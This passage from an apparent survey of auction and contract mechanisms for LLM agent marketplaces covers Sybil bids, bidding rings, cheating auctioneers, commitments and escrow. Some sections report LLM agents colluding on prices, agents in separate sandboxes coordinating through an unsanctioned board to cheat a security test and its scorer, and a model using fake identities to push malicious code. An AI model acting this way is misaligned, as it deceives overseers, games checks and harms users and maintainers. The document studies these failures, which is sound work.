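A marketplace can instead make extra names expensive. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives an example that fits a manager choosing at random among equally good bidders. A reward of 10 goes to one name, three rivals have one name each, and every name costs 0.1. A bidder expects 10 × 1/4 − 0.1 = 2.4 with one name and 10 × 2/5 − 0.2 = 3.8 with two.

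By the same formula, the bidder does best with 14 names. The fee would have to be 1.5 to make a second name unprofitable, and an honest bidder would then expect 1 instead of 2.5. The random choices in COALESCE would also reward a provider for registering many times.

Fees work even less well in the two-task auction. Y can gain 8 by bidding 0 under two names, so the fee must be at least 4 per name to remove the profit. But X earns only 2 from winning honestly and would not pay 4 to take part. If names last for many auctions, the fee per auction falls, but it also falls for Y's false names.

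Conitzer and Yokoo describe an approach that takes less work because the mechanism checks only some identities. After the bids are in, selected bidders must prove their real-world identities. A party can use the same proof for only one name, so it can't verify the others. The mechanism removes any selected name without proof and recalculates the result. In the two-task auction, the manager asks for proof for both of Y's names, Y can provide it for only one, and X wins.

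To be fully effective, the mechanism must check at least two names in every group of bids that one party could profitably have made. Losing bidders often need no check, so most participants can stay anonymous. But an outside authority must issue the proof of identity, and a company with several subsidiaries may have several valid proofs.

### Bidding rings

Checking identities does not prevent collusion between bidders that are separate parties. A bidding ring is a group of bidders that agree to limit competition among themselves and share the gain.

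In the telephone auction, MCI normally wins by bidding 18 cents against AT&T's 20 and Sprint's 23, and it receives 20. If AT&T agrees not to bid, MCI receives 23, and the two companies can share the extra 3 cents. AT&T has no reason to break the agreement during the auction. An honest bid of 20 would still lose, and to win, AT&T would have to bid below 18 and carry the call at a loss.

The ring is more stable under the second-price rule than under a rule that pays the winner its own bid. If the winner were paid its own bid, MCI would have to bid about 22 to benefit from the agreement, and AT&T could betray it by bidding 21 and keeping a profit of 1 cent. Under the second-price rule, MCI can keep bidding 18 and still receive the higher price, which removes AT&T's temptation to undercut it. The property that makes honest bidding safe therefore also protects the ring. MCI might still refuse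 to hand over AT&T's share afterwards, so the ring needs some trust or repeated business.

Under the VCG rule, even bidders who would lose with honest bids can profit by colluding. Two separate companies could take Y's place, each able to do one task for 6. If both bid honestly, X wins at 10. If both bid 3, they win and receive 7 each, so each gains 1. Neither can earn more by switching to an honest bid, because its payment depends on the other company's bid, not its own.

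An auction that is protected against false names can still be vulnerable to collusion. Yokoo and colleagues give an example with two goods in which bidders gain nothing from false names under the VCG rule, yet two bidders can cut their payments from 8 each to zero by each pretending to want only one good. A maximum price limits what colluders can gain. If the telephone customer refuses to pay more than 21 cents, the ring's gain falls from 3 cents to 1.

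False names can also hurt the ring. If a ring divides its earnings equally among its members, each member has a reason to join under several names. For second-price auctions in which bidders' valuations follow the same distribution, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that no efficient bidding ring can resist false names. A ring can protect itself by reducing the total payout as more names join, but its members then lose part of what they gained by colluding.

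### Collusion among language models

A provider that has written an LLM agent can run a copy under a second name by changing a few lines of configuration, and both can bid on the same job with different prices or writing styles. Adding more names requires no extra staff.

Copies of a model that belong to different companies might coordinate without any agreement. If their instructions are similar, each agent may reason that its rival will respond as it does, so a high price is safe. However, experiments suggest that language models don't need to be identical to keep prices high.

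In experiments by Fish and colleagues, which *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises, LLM agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to coordinate. Seemingly harmless changes in prompt wording affected how much they colluded, and their written plans suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixing different models does not reliably disrupt collusion, and growing more alike does not make pairs of the same model collude more strongly.

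*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested a market in which the buyers and sellers were LLM agents that posted offers over several rounds and remembered earlier ones. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other in ordinary language. Mixing different models did not always reduce collusion, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers compromised with buyers significantly more often than GPT-4.1 sellers did. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, while pressure to make more profit made it start sooner and go further.

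The results apply most directly to marketplaces where the same agents meet repeatedly. A single sealed-bid auction gives agents less chance to learn that a rival will keep its price high. Managers can also withhold the losing bids after an auction to give agents less information to coordinate on. Telling agents not to collude may achieve little. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes an experiment in which an enforcement mechanism reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not. In an open market, the manager also does not write the bidders' prompts.

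### Two incidents in 2026

Sealed bids protect a manager only if the bidders can't communicate privately. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, puts the number at about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, restricted environments meant to isolate them. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the security test they were taking, and they then worked together to get the scoring system to accept it. The agents were not bidding for work, so the incident is not evidence of price-fixing, but it shows that separate sandboxes do not guarantee that agents act independently.

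In the other incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during a July test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to the institute's statement, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the agent created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer noticed and refused.

According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, the institute cautioned that its test design had encouraged the behaviour. In October, however, the institute wrote in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate in replays. A Sybil attack therefore no longer requires a person to think of it, at least under conditions like those of the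 test.

### ERC-8004 and other registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it as an extension of A2A, which they said "assumes trust between Server Agent and Client Agent". The standard has separate registries for identity, client feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. A party registers an identity by creating a numbered token. The party can later link the token to a file that describes the agent and gives the address of its A2A card. The owner can transfer the token to someone else.

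This gives each agent a lasting identifier and shows which blockchain account controls it, but one party can still register many agents or open many accounts. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, concedes that Sybil attacks are still possible and leaves it to others to build systems that judge which reviewers to trust.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 agent registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and a declared service. On Ethereum, 1% of the accounts owned 58.5% of the agents, and a single transaction could register as many as 182 agents.

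These figures alone do not prove fraud. A platform may register identities for its customers, and one account on Base transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens to different addresses. Widely spread ownership also does not prove that the owners are independent, because one party can hold any number of accounts. This applies even to BNB Smart Chain, which had the most even distribution.

The feedback registry shows clearer signs of abuse. Its contract forbids an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating that agent, but an owner can fund a new account and rate the agent from there. Xiong and colleagues traced reviewers' accounts back to whoever first funded them and flagged groups with a common source as Sybils. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Some of these reviewers may be innocent, since a company that funds its customers' accounts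 would produce the same pattern. But many of the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to many agents, which looks automated.

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per party instead of per account, grouping accounts by their funding or by an attested identity. Funding links are easy to check, but attackers can easily hide them once they know about the rule. Attested identity is stronger but again requires Douceur's trusted authority. A manager could not use either method to determine whether two independently owned agents run the same model. A developer pointed out in the *ERC-8004* discussion forum that neither A2A nor ERC-8004 includes the underlying model in an agent's signature.

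Current LLM protocols omit the known defences against false names, even though ERC-8004's text acknowledges the problem. A2A and ERC-8004 both establish who controls a name but not how many names that party has, and neither includes a rule against bidding rings. The VCG-style auction that Albayaydh and Zhao want to run over A2A would therefore be open to Y's trick unless the marketplace also checked the winners' identities before awarding the work.

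## When the manager or the marketplace cheats

Identity checks protect the manager, but bidders also have to trust whoever receives their bids. In a truthful mechanism, those bids are meant to reveal their real costs. The recipient can read bids early, leak them, leave some out or announce a false result. In the contract net, the manager received the bids. Many later systems put a marketplace between managers and bidders, which prevents some of these abuses and makes others possible.

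### The weaknesses of MAGNET

Jaiswal, Kim and Gini (2004) examined MAGNET, their own group's marketplace for tasks, in *Design and Implementation of a Secure Multi-Agent Marketplace*. A manager sends the market a request for quotes. The market notifies contractors, collects their bids and passes them to the manager. The manager picks the cheapest workable combination of bids and pays each winner what it bid. The market also keeps records and settles disputes.

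MAGNET's designers had not considered security, and Jaiswal and colleagues found the following weaknesses:

- Agents did not encrypt their messages, so an eavesdropper could read a bid or change it.
- Agents did not authenticate, so a contractor couldn't tell who had really sent a request, and a manager couldn't tell who had really sent a bid.
- A winning contractor could back out and deny having bid.
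- An insider at the market could open bids early and tell a favoured contractor what price to beat.
- The market could change the closing time in a request on its way to contractors, or stop a bid from reaching the manager.

Ordinary encryption and signatures protect against eavesdroppers and impostors, but much less against a marketplace insider whose job is to handle the messages.

### The repair, step by step

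Jaiswal and colleagues kept the market but made its actions visible to the other agents:

1. The manager signs its request, and the market posts it on a public board. If the market changes the deadline, the manager can see that.
2. A contractor signs its bid, encrypts it with a new key and sends it through relays that hide where it came from. It adds a random number and a locked copy of the key.
3. The market posts the random number with a hash of the whole message, so the contractor can check that its bid arrived unchanged.
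4. After the deadline, the contractor sends the key to the market, with a second copy for the manager.
5. The manager opens the bids, picks a winner and posts a signed notice containing the winner's random number.

The locked copy of the key is a fallback for when a contractor never sends the key in step 4. It is locked with a time-lock puzzle, which can't be solved faster by adding computers because each step needs the result of the one before. The contractor multiplies two large primes to get *n*, chooses a number *a*, and uses *a* raised to the power 2^*t*, modulo *n*, to hide the key. The contractor can compute this value quickly because it knows the primes, but anyone else has to square *a* *t* times in a row. The key inside the puzzle is also encrypted for the manager, so the market can solve the puzzle without being able to read the bid.

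Solving the puzzle takes a fixed amount of computation, so the time it takes depends on the computer. If speed is proportional to clock rate, a puzzle that takes a 1.2 GHz processor a day takes a 2.4 GHz processor half a day. Jaiswal and colleagues tested processors across that range. A contractor therefore has to guess the speed of the fastest computer the manager can get.

### What the repair still assumes

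The design assumes that the manager never colludes with a contractor, because colluding would risk losing a better bid. That makes sense for a manager spending its own money, but less so for an employee who takes bribes or an orchestrator whose provider also sells contractor agents. The manager also doesn't have to explain its choice, since Jaiswal and colleagues treat MAGNET's auctions as private and don't address whether the winner is chosen fairly.

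A contractor whose bid never appears on the board knows that something went wrong but has trouble proving it, because the market gives no signed receipt and can say that the bid never arrived.

Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that anonymity lets an attacker send many junk bids and never supply the keys, so the manager has to solve every puzzle to find out that the bids are junk. They considered group signatures, which show that a signer belongs to a group and let a group manager identify the signer later. If the market were the group manager, it could identify bidders early. A signature that hid the signer from everyone until a set time would solve this, but they knew of no practical one.

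*A Secure Protocol for the Electronic Auction* (2007) reported further weaknesses: replayed messages, loss of anonymity, and collusion between a manager and a contractor. Its remedies include tickets and sequence numbers for contractors, random numbers generated by the market, and published data on how the winner was chosen, which MAGNET kept private. All but the last give the market more work, which is awkward in a design meant to reduce trust in the market.

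Jaiswal and colleagues programmed the encryption but not the public board or the anonymous relays, so they never tested the whole protocol.

### Inventing a bid

A second-price auction lets a dishonest auctioneer cheat by inventing a bid, which MAGNET's rule did not. In the telephone auction, MCI bids 18 cents, AT&T 20 and Sprint 23, so MCI should receive 20. But the customer's telephone runs the auction, so it can claim that someone bid 19 and pay MCI 19. MCI can't detect the lie, because a real bid of 19 would have looked the same.

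Sandholm's review, *Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions*, lists lying auctioneers and the need for bidders to reveal sensitive information among the limitations of the second-price auction for software agents. For example, when a telephone auctions a call to carriers, an honest bid from MCI reveals that it can carry the call for 18 cents. The telephone could then use that figure to set a maximum price for the next call.

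The VCG rule can make lying far more profitable for the manager. In the chain of five contractors that each do one step for 1, the only alternative costs 15. The manager therefore owes each contractor 15 minus the 4 that the other contractors cost, which is 11 each and 55 in total. If the manager invents an alternative at 6, it owes each contractor only 6 − 4 = 2, or 10 in total.

A marketplace may instead want to lie to raise the price. Brandt, in *Cryptographic Protocols for Secure Second-Price Auctions*, considers collusion between auctioneers and bidders unrealistic in most cases, because auctioneers usually earn a share of the selling price and so want it to be high. In a task auction, the same commission would give the marketplace a reason to side with the contractor. It could hide AT&T's bid, and the customer would then pay 23 cents.

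If the winner receives its own bid, an invented bid doesn't change the price. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, summarise a proof by Akbarpour and Li that covers sales of a single item in which the seller maximises expected revenue. They call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot gain by cheating in ways that bidders can't detect. No auction of this kind is truthful, credible and limited to one round:

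| Auction | Truthful | Credible | One round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays its own bid | No | Yes | Yes |
| Winner pays the second price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open auction with a rising price | Yes | Yes | No |

For tasks, the price in the open auction would start high and fall until one contractor was left. The choice of rule depends partly on whom the participants distrust. A second-price rule protects the manager from contractors that inflate their costs, but exposes contractors to a manager that invents bids. Ferreira and Weinberg report that major advertising exchanges gave up second-price auctions because their customers wanted transparency.

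### Commit and reveal

If every bid must carry a bidder's signature, the auctioneer can't simply make one up. Brandt points out that the auctioneer can still read the real bids and then have a friendly bidder submit a new one. Since false names are easy to create, the auctioneer may even be able to submit that bid itself under one. Bidders therefore have to commit to their bids before anyone else can read them.

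In a commit-and-reveal auction, each bidder first sends a commitment, such as a hash of its bid combined with a random number to prevent guessing. The auctioneer publishes all the commitments at the deadline. The bidders then reveal their bids and random numbers, and anyone can check them against the commitments.

Ferreira and Weinberg explain that an auctioneer can still cheat by committing to many fake bids and revealing only the useful ones. For example, the telephone could plant bids of 16, 17 and 19 cents. Once MCI has revealed its bid of 18, the telephone hides the 16 and 17, which would have won, and reveals the 19, so MCI receives 19 cents instead of 20. Cancelling the auction whenever a committed bid isn't revealed would let any bidder sabotage it by committing and then not revealing a bid.

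Their remedy is to fine the bidder for each hidden bid and give the money to the winner. In the example, hiding two bids saves the telephone 1 cent, so a fine of more than half a cent per bid would make this trick unprofitable. But the auctioneer must set the fine before it knows the bids. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a large enough fine exists if very high valuations are sufficiently rare. For some other distributions, no fine is large enough, even with a single buyer. An honest bidder that loses its connection also has to pay the fine.

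Brandt's protocol reveals less. Each bidder encrypts a separate yes or no for every possible price, and the auctioneer asks for the keys one at a time. In a task auction, the auctioneer can start at the highest price and work down until only one bidder is still willing. The telephone would learn that MCI bid below 20 cents, but not how far below, so MCI's cost would stay secret for the next call. The auctioneer learns more about the losers' bids, and all bidders have to stay available to supply keys.

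### Splitting the auctioneer or checking its work

Another approach is to divide the auctioneer's job among several servers. *The design and implementation of a secure auction service* (Franklin and Reiter, 1996) describes a service that works correctly as long as fewer than a third of its servers are malicious. With seven servers, two can be corrupt. Each bidder splits its bid into seven shares, and any three shares reveal the bid while two reveal nothing. Bidding closes only when three servers have called for it, so two corrupt servers cannot end it early.

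A patent on the design, *Secure auction systems*, describes a subtler attack, in which an insider diverts a bid to another auction that closes sooner in order to read it early. To prevent this, each bid contains the identifier of its own auction. The patent also suggests giving each employee access to fewer than a third of the servers, so that a bidder gains nothing by bribing one person. This only works if different people control the servers, since a bidder could compromise all seven by bribing an administrator who controlled them all.

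Bidders in this service enclose digital cash for the full amount of their bids, and the servers can spend only the winner's cash. In a task auction the contractor receives the money, so it would have to enclose a deposit instead.

*Practical Secrecy-Preserving, Verifiably Correct and Trustworthy Auctions* (Parkes, Rabin and colleagues, 2006) describes an auction with a single auctioneer, who must prove that the result is correct. Bidders commit to encrypted bids and get signed receipts, which MAGNET lacked. A bidder with a receipt can appeal if its commitment is missing from the public board. Bidders can also send copies to notaries, who act as witnesses but cannot read the bids.

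After the deadline, the auctioneer decrypts the bids privately and publishes a proof that it chose the right winner and price. The encryption lets anyone subtract one encrypted bid from another without learning either. The arithmetic wraps around at a very large number, so a negative difference becomes a huge positive one. If it wrapped at 15, 5 − 3 would give 2, but 3 − 5 would give 13. The auctioneer can therefore show that one bid is at least as high as another by proving that both bids and their difference are small.

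Parkes and colleagues also propose a service that publishes an encryption key now and the matching decryption key at a fixed later time. If all bids are encrypted with this key from the start, neither a bidder nor the auctioneer can hide a bid afterwards, but everyone has to trust the service not to release the decryption key early.

For 100 bidders, an ordinary PC of the time needed about two hours to prepare the proofs and less than half an hour to check them. That is acceptable for a large contract but far too slow for an agent assigning a one-minute job. The auctioneer also sees every bid once the auction closes, and Parkes and colleagues rely on contracts and the auctioneer's reputation to keep it from passing the bids on.

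### Platforms that score the bidders

In some recent LLM designs, the platform scores the agents as well as receiving their bids. In *Agora* (2026), the platform calculates each agent's bid rather than letting the agent name a price. It asks the agent how confident it is, adjusts the answer and combines it with the agent's cost and speed. The highest bid wins. A higher weight on cost favours cheaper or faster agents, so whoever sets the weights can influence who gets the work. A losing agent would need the weights, the adjustments and the other agents' figures to check the result.

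*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) lets agents learn their own bidding strategies, but a central LLM can first read the task and give each agent a relevance score from 0 to 10, which the agents use to work out their bids. If the central model wrongly gave an agent a low score, the agent might bid too little for work it could do well, even though the auction was run honestly.

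The mediator in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* sees each bid with the bidder's name. If the mediator leaked one bidder's offer to a rival, the rival could win by promising to finish slightly sooner, and the mediator's signature on the award would still be valid.

A registry can favour an agent without scoring it. Faghih and colleagues found that some models are more likely to choose whatever is listed first, so a registry could win work for its own agents by always listing them first, without publishing anything false.

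Sornwanee (2026), in *Very Credible Auction*, argues that even paying winners their own bids offers little protection when a platform can change its rules after seeing the bids. Sornwanee models a sale, but the argument also applies to tasks. Suppose two contractors compete, and each one's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A contractor with a cost of 40 would normally bid 70. A platform that knows this strategy can calculate the cost, 2 × 70 − 100 = 40, and offer 41. The contractor still gains by accepting, even if it had planned to refuse anything below 70. The platform could also make the offer later or under another name. For a single buyer, Sornwanee proves that the only stable outcome is a fixed price that doesn't depend on what the buyer says.

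### Sealed bids over A2A

A2A has no bidding step, so it does not offer sealed bids. A client can ask several agents for quotes, and encryption hides these from outsiders, but the client can read each quote as soon as it arrives. The client can show one contractor's quote to another, which is normal bargaining unless it promised secrecy. It can also make up a rival's quote. A contractor can authenticate the client and keep a record of their messages, but it cannot learn from A2A who else made an offer or how the client compared the offers.

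The auction format that Albayaydh and Zhao propose for A2A fills only part of this gap. Their software blocks any bid addressed to a rival before bidding closes. But each bidder sends the auctioneer its price and the hash of that price in the same message, so the auctioneer can read the price and plant a bid just above it. To fix this, bidders could leave the price out of the first message, provided all the hashes were published before anyone revealed a bid. The format would then also need a rule for bids that stay hidden, which it currently lacks.

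The format requires the auctioneer to calculate payments by the VCG rule. The software that checks messages could recalculate the payments if it had access to every bid, but it couldn't distinguish a planted bidder from a real one. This software can also read the bids, so if the manager or the platform runs it, contractors are still trusting the same party.

A2A therefore leaves out the known defences against a dishonest auctioneer. Albayaydh and Zhao take commitments from the older literature, citing Nisan and Ronen, but use them only to hold bidders to their word. Their literature review covers auction theory and formal verification, but not secure auction services such as Franklin and Reiter's.

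## Keeping and breaking a contract

Even after an honest auction picks the right contractor at a fair price, the contractor may drop the job for a better one, or the manager may cancel it halfway.

### Binding bids and free cancellation

In the contract net, bids were binding, but the manager could cancel a contract at will. Smith made bids binding to save messages. In DCS, the network that inspired his design, nodes could refuse an award, which took at least one extra message per contract. A contract net node that won several tasks queued them and did them in order. To keep a node from winning far more work than it could handle, Smith let only idle nodes bid, and only once at each opportunity.

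Nodes followed these rules because their programmers had built the rules in. Free cancellation also depended on who had built the nodes. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) points out that it worked because a contractor would accept losing part of its effort without compensation. A company that pays for its agent's computing time would object to that loss.

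Self-interested contractors can bid on every task and carry out only the best ones. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (2021), a review of agents in supply chains, describes contractors in contract net systems that drop a task when a better one appears, forcing the manager to repeat the auction. By then, the honest bidders that lost the first auction may have taken other work. A manager can also cheat by asking for interim reports, cancelling just before the final report, and keeping most of the work without paying.

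A malicious contractor can win a task in order to block it. Suppose a saboteur wins the job of translating a carmaker's recall notice by Friday. It reports progress until Thursday night, so the manager has no reason to re-announce the task, and then delivers nothing. Under Smith's queue, it can also excuse the delay by saying that it is still busy with earlier awards.

### A price for leaving

Most negotiation systems for self-interested agents made contracts binding on both sides. That is wasteful when circumstances change, for example when a contractor's server breaks down or the manager finds a much cheaper offer. The parties could write a contract that lists every such event and its consequences, but Sandholm and Lesser argue that this rarely suits software agents, because their owners can't foresee every event, there are too many combinations of events to list, and a party may lie about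 an event that only it can observe.

They propose leveled commitment contracts instead, an idea from their earlier *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (1996). The contract sets a penalty for each party, and either party can leave at any time, for any reason, by paying its penalty to the other.

Suppose a contractor expects to gain 4 from a job, then gets an outside offer worth 9, and the penalty for leaving is 3. If it leaves, it nets 9 − 3 = 6, which is better than 4, and the manager can put the 3 towards a replacement. If the replacement costs the manager only 2 more, both are better off. If it costs 10 more, the manager loses 7 while the contractor gains 2, a combined loss of 5. A penalty above 5 would have made the contractor stay.

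Such a contract lets a contractor bid on everything but makes doing so expensive. A contractor that wins ten tasks and can do only one owes nine penalties, or 27 in this example. Sandholm and Lesser count some overbidding as an advantage, because an agent can bid on a rough estimate, do the careful calculation only if it wins, and pay the penalty to leave if the job turns out to be bad.

### Waiting for the other side to leave

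A contractor with a better offer may still keep the contract because the manager might break it first. The contractor would then collect the manager's penalty, pay none itself, and be free to take the outside offer.

Suppose the manager's penalty is also 3, and the contractor has to decide first. Leaving gives it 6. Staying gives it 9 + 3 = 12 if the manager then leaves and 4 if the manager stays. If the manager leaves with probability *q*, staying has an expected value of 12*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 8*q*, so the contractor stays whenever *q* is above 1/4. The manager may reason the same way when it has to decide first. Two parties that would both gain from ending a contract can therefore end up keeping it.

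Sandholm and Lesser show that it can still be worth letting agents leave a contract. In their main example, the manager expects to find someone else to do the job for between 0 and 100, or 50 on average. The contractor expects other work paying between 0 and 110, or 55 on average. No binding contract suits both, because the manager won't pay more than 50 and the contractor won't accept less than 55.

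The contract then sets a price of 52.5. The manager pays a penalty of 30 for leaving, and the contractor pays 20. The manager leaves if it finds a price below 22.5, which happens with probability 0.225. A contractor that ignored this possibility would leave for any offer above 72.5, the price plus its penalty, but a strategic contractor leaves only for an offer above about 87. Even so, the manager expects to pay about 46 instead of 50, and the contractor expects to earn about 62 instead of 55.

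They also prove a more general result. Suppose there is some chance that the manager's outside price will fall below what the contractor expects to earn elsewhere, and the contractor's outside offers have an upper limit. Then, for any binding contract, some leveled commitment contract gives both sides a higher expected gain.

The proofs assume two risk-neutral parties that know the odds of each other's outside offers. If one party has these odds wrong, the other may be worse off. The order of decisions also matters when no trusted third party collects them, because the last party to announce can hear that the other is breaking the contract, claim that it had meant to keep it, and collect the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser solve this by having both parties send encrypted decisions before either releases its key, much as in a commit-and-reveal auction.

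### Attackers who can pay or vanish

Sandholm and Lesser assume that an agent that breaks a contract will pay the penalty. But an agent using a throwaway identity can agree to any penalty and then disappear without paying. Requiring a deposit in advance secures the penalty only up to the amount of the deposit.

An attacker with money can break the contract and pay the penalty. If missing Friday's deadline costs the carmaker 500 and the penalty is 3, the attacker does 500 worth of damage for 3. Raising the penalty to 500 would compensate the carmaker, but it would also drive away honest contractors. A contractor with a 2% risk of breaking down would expect to lose 10 in penalties on a job that earns it 4.

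US spectrum auctions based the penalty for withdrawing on the actual loss. A bidder that withdrew paid the difference if the next sale brought a lower price. An equivalent rule for tasks would make a departing contractor pay any amount its replacement charges above the original price. Sandholm and Lesser object that bidders then have to decide whether to withdraw without knowing how much they will owe. The rule also doesn't compensate the manager for the delay.

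A saboteur has no reason to announce that it is leaving, so a contract also needs a deadline after which the manager can treat a missing result as an exit. Exit penalties that rise over time would help too. Sandholm and Lesser suggest them to stop agents from endlessly leaving and re-signing contracts, but rising penalties also reflect the greater damage of a late exit, which leaves the manager less time to recover. They also give an honest contractor in trouble a reason to say so early.

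### Cancelled and abandoned tasks in A2A

An A2A client can ask an agent to cancel a task but may not learn whether the work has stopped. The manual page for Redpanda's A2A tool, *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, describes cancellation as cooperative and notes that the agent may already have finished. *Cancel Agent Task*, in the documentation for the Agno agent framework, warns that the "canceled" status acknowledges the request but does not prove that an active worker has stopped. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says a client should expect no more updates after a cancellation, if the agent supports cancellation. The client can therefore infer little from a lack of updates, which matters if the agent was making bookings or payments.

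Smith's termination message also ended all subcontracts. An A2A client can't see whether the remote agent has delegated work, so it relies on that agent to cancel any delegated tasks too.

A2A has no state for an abandoned task, so a contractor that abandons one can mark it as failed or leave it as "working". Ghumare explains that, by default, a client's request does not return until the task ends or pauses for input. A contractor that does nothing can therefore keep a careless client waiting until a time limit elsewhere in the network cuts the connection. A2A does not penalize either side for any of this.

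### Contracts with budgets and deadlines

Some researchers have added contracts on top of such protocols. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a system in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Its contracts specify a task's inputs and outputs, the skills an agent may use, limits on resources and time, and conditions for success and termination. An active contract ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated (over budget), expired (out of time) or terminated (cancelled from outside). An orchestrator can issue subcontracts, but their budgets can't add up to more than its own.

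Ye and Tan tell the agent how much of its budget remains, but they don't rely on it to stay within the budget. A separate monitor checks consumption after each action and halts the agent if it has exceeded a limit. The monitor can't interrupt a single call to a model, because the number of tokens (units of text) used is available only after the call ends. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

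In a test on 70 programming problems, contracts cut average token use from 34,606 to 3,461. Agents with contracts solved 52.9% of the problems and agents without them solved 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The contracts allowed only three rounds of revision instead of six, so it is unclear how much the token budget itself contributed.

This protects a manager that runs its contractors itself. It does not work with another company's A2A agent, because the client can't put a monitor around that agent.

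Prakash, who also tested routing by claimed quality, designed delegation contracts for that case. The client attaches an objective, success criteria, a budget, a deadline and a rule for failures to its request, then checks the result. If the limit was 6,000 tokens and the contractor reports using 8,200, the client can reject the result. But the contractor could falsely report 5,900 instead. Prakash acknowledges this, and describes the contracts as a way to express intent and support audits, "not adversarial enforcement".

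The client also keeps the output of a rejected task. If clients paid only for fulfilled contracts, a dishonest client could set an impossibly tight budget and get the work for free.

### Escrow and stakes

*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that ordinary contract enforcement fails for agents, because nobody can sue them and the worst consequence they face is termination. It proposes smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and release it when conditions are met. The manager puts the payment in escrow, and the program releases it once the contractor submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished the task. Producing such a proof for a translation or a market report is a separate problem.

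Escrow assures the contractor that the money exists and saves the manager from paying for work that isn't delivered. It does not deter blocking, because a saboteur that lets the recall notice miss its deadline loses only a fee it never wanted.

To back its commitment, the contractor has to put up something of its own. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), the service fee stays in escrow until the work passes an evaluation. If the task involves moving the user's money, the provider also posts collateral first, and the user can buy cover from an underwriter. *AgentCity* (2026) records a separate locked stake for each agent and task. An agent that wins ten tasks needs ten stakes, which limits how many tasks it can accept that it might later drop.

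Stakes can also encourage an honest contractor to guess, if it would lose as much by admitting that it can't do a job as by failing. *SYLVA* (2026), a market for LLM agents with escrow and stakes, therefore lets agents abstain without a penalty. In its scoring, a result that passes verification earns 1, a failure loses 0.60 and abstaining earns 0.08. An agent with a probability *p* of passing does better to abstain if *p* − 0.60(1 − *p*) < 0.08, that is, if *p* is below 42.5%. Penalty-free abstention is safest when limited to the early part of a task, since a saboteur could otherwise hold the task until the last moment and then abstain.

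Many proposals do not specify the amounts. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) lists deposits of computing resources, public audit records and escrow as possible means of enforcement, but leaves the detailed design to future work. Payment protocols do not supply these details either. Xiong and colleagues place x402, a protocol for paying agents, in a settlement layer separate from the layer used to decide whom to trust.

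LLM agents may be able to work out the terms themselves. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview published by the British research agency ARIA, Marro describes a project in which pairs of agents that did not trust each other negotiated agreements and turned them into smart contracts. Marro says that agents can do in seconds what takes companies months, and that nobody can undermine the resulting enforcement. The enforcement claim holds at most for money the program already controls, because a smart contract can confiscate a deposit but can't make an agent finish a job. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested a range of models on a bargaining task and found that they performed poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions, as managers and contractors often are.

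### Agents that exist for one task

A penalty is meant to influence whoever pays it, but many LLM agents exist only for one task, so they own nothing and have no future business to lose. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* notes that promises from such agents may be "cheap talk". Ye and Tan reach a similar conclusion. They simply halt an agent that breaks its contract and hold the orchestrator responsible for its allocation of the work.

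That makes sense when one company runs all the agents. When the agents belong to different companies, the penalty has to fall on the provider, which has money and writes the agent's instructions. A manager can pursue a provider for payment if it has identified the provider, for instance through a domain name and a signed agreement. Otherwise, it can only take a deposit.

Chains of contractors complicate this. If a contractor owes its manager 30 for failing and holds a deposit of only 3 from the subcontractor that caused the failure, it must cover the other 27 itself. Sandholm and Lesser also warn that when one agent leaves its contract, it can become worthwhile for the next agent to leave, and so on along the chain.

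Deposits also let managers cheat by assigning an impossible job and claiming the deposit when the contractor fails. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that audits must distinguish an agent's failure to carry out a task from malicious instructions, so that liability falls on the right party in a delegation chain.

A2A lacks the classical defence, leveled commitment, because it neither sets a price for leaving a contract nor provides a way to collect one. Researchers have reinvented parts of this defence in designs that use stakes and escrow. These provide the guaranteed payment that Sandholm and Lesser assumed, but the designs mostly use them to punish failure and seldom let either side pay to leave. Ye and Tan build on Smith's contract net, and Prakash builds on software contracts and cloud service agreements, but neither paper discusses leveled commitment.

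## Checking the work

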